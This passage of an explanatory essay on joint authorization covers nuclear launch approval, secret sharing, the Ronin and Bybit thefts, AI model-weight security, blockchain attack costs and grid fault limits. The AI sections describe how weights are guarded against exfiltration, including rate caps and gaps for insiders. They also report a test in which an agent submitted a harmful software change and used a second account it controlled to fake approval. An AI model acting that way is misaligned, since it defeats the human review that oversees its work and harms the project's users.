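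Several proposals would require a second approval only when there is time for one. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would require the president to get congressional approval before a nuclear first strike. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the defense secretary certify that a launch order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except during an enemy attack.

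Knight-Boyle objects that officials might disagree about whether an attack was under way, and that a veto for unelected officials could be unconstitutional. She adds that the defense secretary may not be much of a check because he owes his job to the president, and that he could be dead or out of reach in a crisis. She concludes that sole authority may be the best system available, and takes this as a reason to eliminate nuclear weapons.

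Reaching a second approver for a first strike seems feasible, since the president could turn to any one of several officials. If three officials were each unreachable 10% of the time, independently, all three would be unreachable only 0.1% of the time. An attack on Washington could remove all three at once, but the requirement would not apply then. It is harder to find an approver who can answer quickly and whom the president cannot dismiss. Members of Congress are protected from dismissal by the president but cannot answer quickly.

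### Requiring any five of nine keys

The vote among missile crews is an example of *k-of-n authorization*, in which any k of n parties can act together but a smaller group cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* showed how to apply this to a secret, such as the key to an encrypted file. It begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

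Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a line that has height 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). If the first and third people combine their points, they find that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so its height at x = 0 must be 7. One person alone learns nothing useful, because a line through a single point could have any height at x = 0.

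A scheme that requires five people uses a curve with terms up to x⁴, because it takes five points to determine such a curve. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so four people together learn nothing about the secret.

People need not hold equal numbers of shares. In Shamir's example, signing a company cheque takes three shares. Each executive holds one, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone.

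Secret sharing is vulnerable when the shares are combined, because whoever combines them then holds the whole secret. Many digital treasuries avoid this with *multi-signature* accounts. Each person approves a payment with a separate key, and the software releases the money once it has enough valid signatures.

Suppose a treasury has nine keys and requires five signatures, and a thief has a 10% chance of obtaining any given key. If the keys are independent, the chance that he gets exactly five is:

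126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ = 0.083%

There are 126 ways to choose five keys from nine. Adding the chances of six, seven, eight and nine keys brings the total to about 0.09%. Requiring more signatures makes theft less likely, but raises the chance that too few honest holders are available for the treasury to act. The last column of the table assumes that each holder is unavailable 10% of the time.

| Signatures required | Chance a thief gets enough keys | Chance too few holders are available |
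|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | One in a billion |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.000008% | 23% |
| 9 of 9 | One in a billion | 61% |

Now suppose that four of the nine keys are on the same server, so a thief gets all four or none. He has a 10% chance of getting them, and then needs only one of the other five:

0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 4.1%

He could also succeed without the four by obtaining all five others, but that adds less than 0.001%. The total is about 46 times higher than with independent keys. Each key is as safe as before, so an auditor who inspected them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

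### The Ronin theft

In March 2022 thieves took about $600m from Ronin, a network that moved money in and out of the online game *Axie Infinity*. Ronin had nine *validators*, computers that approve transactions, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five (Fortune, 2022). The game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four. The thieves took the signing keys for those four and got the fifth signature from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, an association of the game's token holders.

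The fifth validator belonged to Axie DAO, which in November 2021 had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with a surge of players. The arrangement ended the following month, but nobody cancelled the permission, so an intruder in Sky Mavis's systems could produce all five signatures. In the example above, five keys that can all be stolen in one breach give a thief a 10% chance of success, the same as a single key.

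According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, the money left in two transactions on 23 March, and the company discovered the theft six days later, after a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network.

Ronin raised the requirement to eight of nine signatures. Even if one company still controlled five keys, a thief who obtained them would need three of the other four, which reduces his chance of success to about 0.04%. But two missing validators can now stop every withdrawal. Sky Mavis also planned to expand to 100 validators, according to The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022). That helps only if different people run them. If Sky Mavis ran 51 of the 100 and a majority could approve withdrawals, breaching that one company would again be enough to steal the funds.

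Ronin also introduced withdrawal limits. In August 2024 a faulty software update caused the system to stop requiring enough signatures. Friendly hackers withdrew about $12m, the most that a single transaction allowed, before the operators halted withdrawals. The hackers returned the money. Joint authorization had failed completely, but the limit kept the possible loss from that transaction to about a fiftieth of what the thieves took in 2022.

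### The Bybit theft

A treasury can keep its keys properly separate and still lose its funds. On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5bn of ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, in the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time.

Bybit's staff, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, were signing a routine transfer out of an account that required several people's signatures. Someone had tampered with the third-party software they used to view the transaction. Their screens showed the transfer they expected, but their signatures handed over control of the account, so the thieves did not need to steal anyone's key.

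The signers were different people with different keys, but they all relied on the same source of information. If three signers each had an independent 10% chance of missing a bad transaction, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. If one false display can fool all of them, the extra signatures add almost no protection. The signers would have been more independent if at least one had checked the payment on equipment from another supplier and confirmed its purpose with a colleague. A compulsory delay on large transfers would have given them time to do this.

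The FBI attributed both thefts to North Korea. A court can collect almost nothing from North Korean state hackers, and they have no honest business with an exchange to lose. K and V in the deterrence condition are therefore close to zero, so even a modest gain makes an attempt worthwhile. Against such attackers, joint authorization has to make the theft fail. Dividing the money among accounts with separate signers and software would limit the loss when a theft succeeds. Bybit survived because it could borrow and buy enough ether to replace its customers' money within days.

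### How AI developers protect model weights

The *weights* of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and a computer needs them to run the model. Someone who steals them can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's monitoring or safety filters. The developer can't undo the theft by recovering the stolen files, because the thief may have made other copies.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 that May. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Someone who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs another person's approval, and has only limited time to use the access.

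The report claims less protection against Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic distinguishes "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights, from "sophisticated" ones, who have such access or can request it. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or government hackers who specifically target the company. Two conspiring employees would both have been in the excluded group. They could also trust each other, whereas the two bodies that had to agree on a budget had conflicting interests.

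Anthropic had not closed these gaps by August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, lists ten controls on the weights, including two-party approval and limits on outbound data. The controls were still not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable government hackers, and Anthropic said that no leading developer could yet do so. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so an outsider cannot tell how complete the two-party rule is.

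Other developers appear to be in a similar position. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun to block connections from its internal systems to the internet unless someone had explicitly approved them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies at about the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. That level is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders but not well-resourced governments.

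Some people may also be able to reach the weights without going through the developer's own staff. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic's weights can be only as secure as the cloud companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage, and the post counts Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that might attempt it. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including having several people review code. But requiring a second person at Anthropic to approve access does not constrain an engineer at a cloud company who can reach the machines directly.

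A thief can also gain from a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 contractors at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, which let them use Mythos Preview, a model that was not generally available, for about two weeks. They never reached the weights, and Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. Using a model through the developer's systems is a smaller gain than having a copy of the weights, because the developer can end that access.

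### How a limit on outbound data buys time

Anthropic's more unusual measure is to cap the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights are far bigger than the text it sends to any one user, so a low cap can hinder theft much more than ordinary use.

Anthropic does not publish its limits or the size of its models, but an example shows the effect. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes, and the connection carries 10 gigabits a second, which is 1,250 megabytes. The time needed to copy them is:

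1,000,000 ÷ 1,250 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

If the company limits outbound data to 10 megabits a second, a thousandth of that speed, the copy takes 800,000 seconds, or just over nine days.

Suppose the security team has a 30% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. A theft that takes 13 minutes would go unnoticed more than 99% of the time, but one that takes nine days would go unnoticed only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹). Stopping the copy partway also removes nearly all of the gain, because a model missing half its weights is nearly useless. A thief who steals money at a limited rate, by contrast, keeps whatever he took before he was stopped.

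As with affiliated firms, the cap has to apply to all connections combined, since ten connections at 10 megabits a second each would cut the nine days to 22 hours. A copy compressed to a quarter of the size would take a quarter of the time, and might still be valuable even if it performed slightly worse.

The extra time is useful only if someone is watching. Ronin took six days to discover the loss of $600m. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months from May 2025, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rated Anthropic's models. The setting that disabled the filters had also disabled the log of what they would have caught. A similar fault in the system that monitors outbound data could last longer than any practical delay.

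A company may also need exceptions to the limit for legitimate work, such as copying its models to a new data centre in hours instead of weeks. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to do across its security controls. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make an undetected theft very difficult. It also said it might eventually keep the weights on a network with no outside connection.

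These measures may need to improve just to keep the risk constant. Anthropic's 2026 report notes that stealing weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers close other routes, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly. The models are also becoming more valuable. In the deterrence condition, g rises, so the chance of stopping the thief must rise too.

### Whether AI approvers are independent

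AI systems have begun to take part in approvals. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. Human review is slow, so a company whose AI agents do most of the work has a strong incentive to let other AI systems approve it. A second AI approval is less useful the more often the two systems make the same mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured this for forecasting by having GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate the probabilities of events in 568 questions. On average, the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. Some models may have seen the answers to certain questions in training, but the correlation was just as high after the researchers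 removed the suspect questions.

Suppose joint authorization requires two approvers, each of whom wrongly accepts 10% of bad actions (p = 0.1). If r is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both accept the same bad action is p² + r × p × (1 − p).

| Correlation between approvers | Chance that both accept a bad action |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.2 (typical of human forecasters) | 2.8% |
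| 0.77 (the three AI models) | 7.9% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.77, the second approver prevents only about a fifth of the first one's mistakes. The comparison is rough, because estimating probabilities is a different task from checking a payment or code, and newer models have replaced those in the study. But better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer substantially more often if they were more accurate models, or if they shared a developer or an underlying architecture.

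Using many models may not solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

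On 98.4% of the questions, however, at least one of the 15 models was right, so giving each model a veto may work better than counting votes. If approvals followed the same pattern, requiring all 15 to agree would let through only 1.6% of bad actions. It would also block every good action that any one model misjudged, and people would have to sort the justified vetoes from the mistaken ones. That extra work could be worth it for a rare and irreversible action, such as copying a model's weights to another company, but probably not for thousands of code changes a day.

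A company that builds its own AI models has a reason to use some reviewer models from other developers. Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor its internal AI traffic, much of which comes from other Claude models. Based on the evidence about models that share a developer, a Claude monitor is more likely than a competitor's to miss the same things as the model it is watching. But using a competitor's model would mean showing it the company's internal work, which creates another security risk. A person or a simple fixed rule, such as a limit on the size of a payment, is likely to fail in different ways from any language model.

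All of these measurements concern honest mistakes. Deliberate rule-breaking could make approvals even less independent, since agents can also learn cheating from one another. An agent might also supply the second approval itself. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave several models internet access and tested them with their normal safeguards removed. In the most serious incident, according to the blogger's account of Anthropic's report, an agent submitted a harmful change to a real open-source software project and used a second account that it controlled to make the change look approved. Whoever counts the approvals therefore has to know who controls each account.

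## Blockchains that compare the cost of an attack with its profit

Ronin's operators knew who held each of their nine keys, but Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest blockchains, let anyone help approve transactions anonymously. Since nobody can sue or dismiss an approver they can't identify, these systems have to make an attack cost more than it earns.

### How strangers keep one ledger

A *blockchain* is a list of transactions, grouped into blocks, and thousands of computers each keep a copy. Every payment carries a digital signature that only someone with the sender's secret key can produce. Each block contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old entry has to redo all the later blocks.

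Signatures don't stop someone from promising the same coins to two people, so the computers have to agree on which payment to accept. They can't give each participant one vote, because one person can pose as thousands. Bitcoin relies on computing power instead. Participants called *miners* race to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and about every ten minutes the winner adds a block and collects new coins and fees. If two versions of the chain exist, the computers accept the one that took the most computing work. Ethereum worked in a similar way until September 2022, when it switched to *proof of stake*, in which people lock up coins and get votes in proportion to the amount.

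Someone with more than half of Bitcoin's computing power can rewrite its recent history. Suppose he sends $10m of coins to an exchange, sells them and withdraws the dollars. Meanwhile, he secretly builds a rival chain in which he sent those coins to another of his accounts. His chain eventually overtakes the public one, and when he publishes it, his payment to the exchange disappears. He has both the dollars and the coins, which is called a *double-spend*. He still can't spend other people's coins, because he doesn't have their keys.

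A court can't take anything from a miner it can't find, so the collectable penalty, K, is zero. The continuation value, V, is also close to zero, because anyone can start mining and new miners keep joining until the business earns little more than its costs. The only deterrent left is the expense of the attack.

Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, give the test that a blockchain then has to pass:

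cost of corruption > profit from corruption

The cost of an attack is the least any attacker would lose by attacking successfully, including bribes and confiscated coins. The profit is the most any attacker could gain, including from bets on the currency's price.

### Why Bitcoin's security is a running cost

Budish (2024) argues in *Trust at Scale* that Bitcoin's way of making attacks unprofitable is extremely expensive. Because anyone can start mining, miners together spend about as much as they earn, which in recent years was about $250,000 a block. An attacker has to outspend them, but only for as long as the attack lasts.

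In Budish's main example, exchanges wait an hour before they release money, and the attacker spreads his payments over another hour. The cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest miners' computing power for about 14 blocks. It costs as much as the honest miners spend on 20 blocks:

1.43 × 14 × $250,000 = about $5m

Any double-spend worth more than $5m would therefore be profitable. To deter a larger one, the network has to pay miners more for every block, whether or not anyone attacks.

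| Attack to deter | Payment per block | Payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | $50,000 | $2.6bn |
| $1bn | $50m | $2.6tn |
| $100bn | $5bn | $263tn |

The last figure is about two and a half times the output of the world economy. The cost rises in proportion to what an attacker could gain because yesterday's mining doesn't prevent an attack today. A bank also pays for guards, but it relies on police and courts that protect many other banks too. As in Becker's model, a credible threat of punishment can deter many crimes without being carried out.

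The $5m may even be an overestimate, because the attacker collects the rewards for the blocks on his own chain. Budish shows that under ideal conditions these rewards would cover the whole cost of the attack.

Attackers have double-spent on smaller networks related to Bitcoin and Ethereum, such as Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic, but not on Bitcoin itself. Budish argues that this is because Bitcoin miners now use chips that are useless for anything else, so an attacker's chips would become worthless if the attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin. He estimates that the miners' equipment is worth about $12.5bn, or 2,500 times the $5m.

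But this deterrent works only if the currency collapses, which would also ruin its honest owners. Some attackers might want a collapse. In April 2024, traders had about $24bn of Bitcoin futures open on cryptocurrency exchanges, so someone who had bet on a fall could make a lot of money by causing one.

### Confiscating the attacker's coins

Proof of stake allows more precise punishment because the software controls the coins that voters have locked up. Ethereum can destroy the coins of a voter who breaks the rules, a penalty called *slashing*. In effect, each voter deposits K in advance.

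Ethereum finalizes a block only when voters with two thirds of the stake have signed it. If two conflicting blocks both reach two thirds, the signatures add up to four thirds of the stake, so voters with at least one third of the stake must have signed both. The signatures show which accounts signed both, even though nobody knows who owns them.

The software also has to act before the attacker withdraws his coins. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, work out when a system can guarantee that a double-spend costs the attacker something without harming honest participants.

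| Honest voters | Message delays | Attacker's share | Can a system guarantee this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes offline | Known maximum | Half or more | No |
| Always online | No known maximum | One third or more | No |
| Always online | Known maximum | Less than two thirds | Yes, with proof of stake |

The first row applies to Bitcoin. Suppose half the participants go silent and later publish their own history. A newcomer sees two histories and can't tell which group went silent, so any rule that punished the dishonest group would punish the honest group if their roles were reversed.

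In the second row, the attacker gives conflicting information to two groups that can't reach each other, then sells his coins before they discover the conflict. To prevent this, the system in the third row makes voters wait before they can withdraw their stake. The wait has to be longer than the time honest people would need to contact one another in an emergency, which might be days or weeks. Ethereum has a withdrawal delay for the same reason.

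The limit is two-thirds because an attacker with more than that could still have more stake than honest voters after the confiscation. An attacker with 60% of the stake loses at least 33 percentage points and keeps at most 27, so honest voters, with 40, are in the majority. An attacker with 70% could keep 37 against the honest voters' 30, which is enough to obstruct the punishment.

Slashing also does little against an attacker who refuses to vote. With a third of the stake, he can stop Ethereum from finalizing blocks, and his missing votes look the same as those caused by a power cut. Ethereum therefore fines validators who don't vote, but the fines build up slowly. Budish calculated in 2024 that halting the network for a day would cost an attacker 0.09% of the honest stake, and halting it for two weeks would cost about 20%.

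### Limiting what an attack can reach

In June 2023 people had staked about $33bn on Ethereum, and the network held about $410bn of assets. Deb and colleagues put the cost of corrupting the network at a third of the stake, or $11bn. An attacker who could take all of these assets would gain far more than that, but they argue that an attacker could reach only a small part of them.

Other computers check every block and would reject one that gave an attacker somebody else's coins. He could still double-spend, but only if his rival history appeared soon after the original, while people were unsure which came first. Even then, reversing a trade that took place entirely on the blockchain would return both sides' assets. He would profit only if the other side had given him something the reversal wouldn't return, such as dollars from an exchange or coins on another network.

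The value at risk is therefore what exchanges and similar services pay out during the period of confusion. Suppose that period lasts four hours. If they pay out $2bn an hour, an attacker could gain at most $8bn but would lose $11bn. At $3bn an hour, the attacker could gain $12bn, and the attack would be profitable. The services could prevent this with a combined limit of $2.5bn an hour, a rate cap like Ronin's withdrawal limit. They could also wait four hours before paying anyone, so that an attacker couldn't steal anything during the confusion.

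Waiting longer before accepting payments also makes Bitcoin cheaper to protect. Budish estimates that if an attacker could double-spend an hour's worth of ordinary transactions, security would cost 30% of the transactions' value when exchanges wait an hour, but 3.3% when they wait a day. Customers would have to put up with much slower payments.

But each exchange sets its own delay, and nobody can see the total amount at risk, a problem Archegos's banks also had. Deb and colleagues propose an insurance market to solve this. An exchange that wants to pay out immediately would buy cover, and if an attack succeeded, it would receive coins confiscated from the attackers. The system would sell cover worth at most a third of the stake, so the insured losses could not exceed what the attackers would lose.

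An attacker might buy all the insurance and get his confiscated coins back as compensation, so the plan destroys part of them. This also gives some protection to small traders who neither wait nor insure, provided the amount destroyed is more than an attacker could take from them.

### GHash.IO and Lido

Capping any one participant's share would address the source of the danger. Two organizations whose shares approached a dangerous level considered capping them.

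GHash.IO was a Bitcoin *mining pool*, a group of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pool's operator decides which blocks they work on. GHash.IO had promised to stay below 40% of Bitcoin's computing power but broke that promise in June 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014). The pool reached 51% in mid-June. *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit* (Pick, 2014) reports that the price of Bitcoin fell by as much as 11% in 12 hours before recovering, and that nobody observed any suspicious activity.

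On 9 July GHash.IO met developers and other companies in London. Its summary of the meeting, *51% Discussion* (2014), says the participants agreed that no technical solution was ready. GHash.IO again promised to stay below 40%, this time by asking miners to leave if it got close. It faced no penalty for breaking the promise. The limit was also rather high, since a miner with 40% of the network's computing power has about an even chance of reversing a payment that is six blocks old, by the formula in Bitcoin's founding paper.

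Lido stakes ether on behalf of its customers and gives them a tradable token in return. People who own a separate token, LDO, vote on how to run it. In 2022 it held slightly over 30% of all staked ether, close to the third that can halt the network. Prominent members of the Ethereum community had suggested caps of between 15% and 33%, according to a thread on Lido's forum, *Should Lido on Ethereum be limited to some fixed % of stake?*

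Danny Ryan, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that LDO holders could order the operators of Lido's computers to censor transactions and could expel any operator who refused. According to The Defiant, Lido users on the forum worried more that centralized exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken would take any business Lido gave up. Another contributor to the thread objected that a blockchain can't depend on companies making their own products worse.

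Lido DAO's voters, who owned the business that the cap would have restricted, voted on it from 24 June to 1 July 2022. A yes would only have led to a second vote on how to apply the limit, according to The Block's *Lido DAO begins voting on whether to limit its Ethereum staking dominance*. Partway through, The Block counted almost 99% of votes against the proposal, and it failed.

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) puts Lido's share at about 30% as of 2023 and cites research that found Bitcoin's four largest pools routinely controlled more than half of its computing power.

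### One owner with many accounts

As at Mango Markets, a limit per account would not be enough. If Ethereum capped each account at 1% of the stake, someone with 30% could split it among thirty accounts.

Maleki and colleagues analyze the cost of maintaining the influence of many participants over time. An owner can divide coins among any number of accounts, move them and reuse them the next day. Posing as 100 participants with $1,000 each therefore takes $100,000, whether for a week or for ten years. If each participant instead had to be a person paid $20 to attend for an hour each week, the total cost would exceed $100,000 within a year and $1m within ten years.

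The paper counts only new spending. At 5% interest, locking up $100,000 to keep the influence also costs $5,000 a year in lost income. But the owner would lose the same interest whether the coins were in one account or a hundred, so splitting them still defeats the cap.

Giving large accounts less weight can make matters worse. If votes equal the square root of an account's coins, an owner with 100 coins gets 10 votes from a single account, but 100 votes by splitting them among a hundred accounts with one coin each.

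A cap works only if people can't get around it by creating more identities. Maleki and colleagues suggest tying participation to verified humans or to particular devices, though they warn that people could rent out their verified status or devices and that software could imitate human participants. Legal registration, which some proposals would require for AI agents, could link accounts to their owners but would end the owners' anonymity.

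### Why small owners are cheap to bribe

Even if a cap did spread power among many independent owners, an attacker could try to bribe them. Newman (2023) argues in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that bribing many small owners costs much less than bribing a few large ones.

Suppose Bitcoin's miners expect future profits worth $10bn in total and would lose all of it after a successful attack. A miner with 60% of the mining power can decide the outcome alone, so he would want at least $6bn to take part. Now suppose that 600 miners have 0.1% each. Each would lose $10m if the attack succeeded, but one miner's choice probably won't change the outcome. If a miner thinks his choice has a one in a thousand chance of being decisive, joining costs him only $10,000 on average. The attacker could bribe all 600 for $6m, plus the mining income they give up during the attack.

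Confiscation changes this, because each attacker loses his own stake. The table compares the two punishments, assuming that the total stake is also worth $10bn and keeps its value.

| Who has the 60% | Bribe if an attack only destroys future profits | Bribe if attackers lose their own stake |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | $6bn | $6bn |
| 600 owners | $6m | $6bn |

Requiring fifteen parties to conspire deterred the $500m breach because each faced a separate punishment. A collapse in Bitcoin's price, by contrast, would hurt the miners who refused the bribe as much as those who took it, so a miner would gain almost nothing by refusing.

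Newman estimates that an attacker could rewrite about a day of Bitcoin's history for an expected $310m at 2023 prices, if miners with 60% of the mining power would take bribes and none of them had more than 5%. Compensating miners for their whole loss would cost about eighty times as much. However, the payments could reach $60bn if the attack went badly, and miners would have to believe that the attacker could pay. A few large miners could cooperate to block some versions of the attack, and an attacker within reach of American courts would risk prosecution for market manipulation.

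Newman considers Ethereum much safer because of slashing, which confiscates the coins of voters who take part in an attack, but this deters them only if ether keeps some value afterward. If an attack makes ether worthless, a voter who refuses the bribe ends up with worthless coins anyway, so the threat of confiscation gives him no reason to refuse.

Pools and staking services create another weakness, because the operator controls more than it owns. Newman points out that an operator who keeps 1% of a pool's profits also bears only 1% of its losses. So the operator might accept a bribe that would be far too small for an owner with the same computing power. Slashing may not solve this, since an operator who stakes customers' coins can lose them without losing much of its own money.

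## Limits on control of electricity grids, cloud services and satellites

A staking service with a third of Ethereum's coins can halt the network, accidentally or deliberately, by switching off its own computers. Large power stations pose a similar danger to electricity grids, so engineers limit how much power a grid may lose through one fault. Cloud computing and satellite internet have no equivalent limit, although banks and armies depend on them.

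### The N-1 rule

Under the *N-1 rule*, a grid with N components must keep working after it loses any one of them. SONI, Northern Ireland's grid operator, applies the rule in its security standard, which draws on EU guidelines. After a single fault, frequency has to stay within set limits and no equipment may be dangerously overloaded.

The current in Britain's grid normally alternates at a frequency of 50 times a second (50 hertz). When a power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the frequency falls. The grid operator pays for reserves, such as batteries, that add power within seconds. If the frequency still drops to 48.8 hertz, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers, because otherwise the whole grid could collapse.

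A grid's reserves have to cover the largest likely loss of power, so one very big power station would raise costs for everyone. Britain therefore limits the size of connections. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that balances the British grid, caps the power that a fault on a power station's connection may remove in its *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard* (2026). *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026) gives the limit as 1,800 megawatts since April 2014, up from 1,320.

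A 2,400MW wind farm, for example, could not use a single line. It could use two 1,200MW lines, but not if both hung from the same pylons, because one lightning strike might then disconnect the whole farm.

National Grid's *GSR015 Industry Consultation* (2013) explains that the limit went up because the benefits of letting larger stations connect outweighed the cost of extra reserves. One such station is Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant under construction. Each of its two reactors will produce about 1,600MW, more than the old limit allowed, and the industry group Regen expects the plant to increase the largest possible loss.

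The limit applies to whatever one fault can disconnect, regardless of who owns it. A company with twenty 1,000MW stations complies as long as no single fault can disconnect more than 1,800MW.

### The power cut of 9 August 2019

On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid operator, then part of National Grid, held reserves for a loss of 1,000MW. According to the energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), the largest single risk was a group of generators near Saltend, in Yorkshire, producing 969MW.

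The operator had reduced their output to that level because of a second danger. Many small generators on local networks had safety devices that switched them off if the frequency fell faster than 0.125 hertz a second. The speed of the fall depends on the grid's *inertia*, the energy stored in its spinning machines:

rate of fall = power lost × 50 ÷ (2 × inertia)

According to Bell, the grid's inertia that afternoon was about 210,000 megawatt-seconds. At that level, losing 969MW would have made the frequency fall by about 0.115 hertz a second, just slowly enough not to set off the safety devices. Any loss above 1,050MW would have set them off.

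At 4:52pm lightning struck a power line north of London. The grid's equipment cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, as designed, but generators then began to disconnect.

| Time after the strike | What stopped generating | Power lost | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | Small generators, Hornsea 1 wind farm, a steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 150MW + 737MW + 244MW | 1,131MW |
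| Next few seconds | Small generators reacting to the falling frequency | 350–430MW | About 1,500MW |
| About 1 minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford, more small generators and a loss of unknown cause | 210MW + 200MW + 100MW | At least 1,990MW |

The first losses made the frequency fall by about 0.135 hertz a second, fast enough to set off the safety devices. Reserves halted the fall for a while, but the later losses took the frequency below 48.8 hertz. Local networks then cut off 892MW of demand, affecting 1.15 million customers, and restored everyone's power within 45 minutes. The railways took longer to recover because some trains had shut down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, and 22 needed a technician to restart them.

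Ofgem found that the rules did not require the operator to prepare for Hornsea 1 and Little Barford failing almost together. The operator counted them as separate risks because no single line connected both to the grid, but the same lightning strike set off both failures. The small generators had many owners, but their identical settings made them behave like one power station.

Even a fault that the rule did cover could have caused a power cut that day. If both lines serving the Saltend generators had failed, small generators would have switched off too, and the total loss would have been at least 1,600MW. The operator's figure of 969MW excluded these knock-on losses, which it normally prepared for only in bad weather or when doing so was cheap enough.

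### What Britain changed

The companies responsible for Hornsea 1 and Little Barford each paid £4.5m into an industry redress fund. The industry sped up a programme to make small generators' safety devices less sensitive. The operator also began publishing a regular analysis comparing the cost of reserves with the risk of power cuts.

The *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025), by the grid operator NESO, proposes to cover every loss of a single generating unit or similar connection, but not every combination of losses. Covering them all would take far more fast-acting reserve than suppliers could provide. NESO would instead buy an extra 200MW for about £3.2m a year. It estimates that once in 30 years the frequency would still fall to 48.8 hertz, the level at which customers start to lose power. The whole policy would cost £173m a year.

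That total includes a £96m saving from running the grid with less inertia. NESO wants the frequency to fall no faster than 0.5 hertz a second after a loss of 1,800MW. By the formula above, that requires 90,000 megawatt-seconds of inertia. The failed unit's own inertia, about 12,000 megawatt-seconds, would also be lost, so the new minimum is 102,000, down from 120,000.

Ofgem hired Keith Bell, an engineering professor, to check the plan. Bell broadly agreed with it but thought NESO had not presented its evidence clearly enough. He pointed out that NESO's method provides no way to decide how much risk is acceptable. He also questioned whether cutting off customers would still work as a last resort, since it disconnects local generators too. In 2019, cutting off 892MW of demand reduced the load on the national grid by only about 350MW.

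Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) records that Ofgem could not decide on the policy in December 2025, asked for more evidence and approved it in May 2026. The process took so long that Ofgem excused NESO from producing a 2026 edition, according to Energy Live News' *NESO misses key grid-risk reports as scrutiny of operator deepens*.

Britain therefore still accepts some risk of simultaneous failures. This may be reasonable for accidents, whose frequency engineers can estimate from past faults. But an estimate of once in 30 years is little use for judging the risk of deliberate shutdowns, because someone who controls several power stations can make them fail together.

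### The reported Starlink shutdown in Ukraine

SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, owns the satellite internet service Starlink. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Reuters (2025) reported that in late September 2022 Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson that Ukrainian forces were trying to retake. Three people familiar with the order said staff had deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

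Surveillance drones lost their connections and long-range artillery struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces told Reuters that these failures stopped their troops from surrounding a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and Kherson.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without identifying any errors. Musk did not respond to Reuters, but he had written in March 2025, "We would never do such a thing." The three sources believed he feared that Ukraine's advance would provoke a Russian nuclear attack, a fear some senior American officials shared. Reuters could not establish exactly when he gave the order or how long the outage lasted. One witness said service was out for several hours, and another said it was out for several days.

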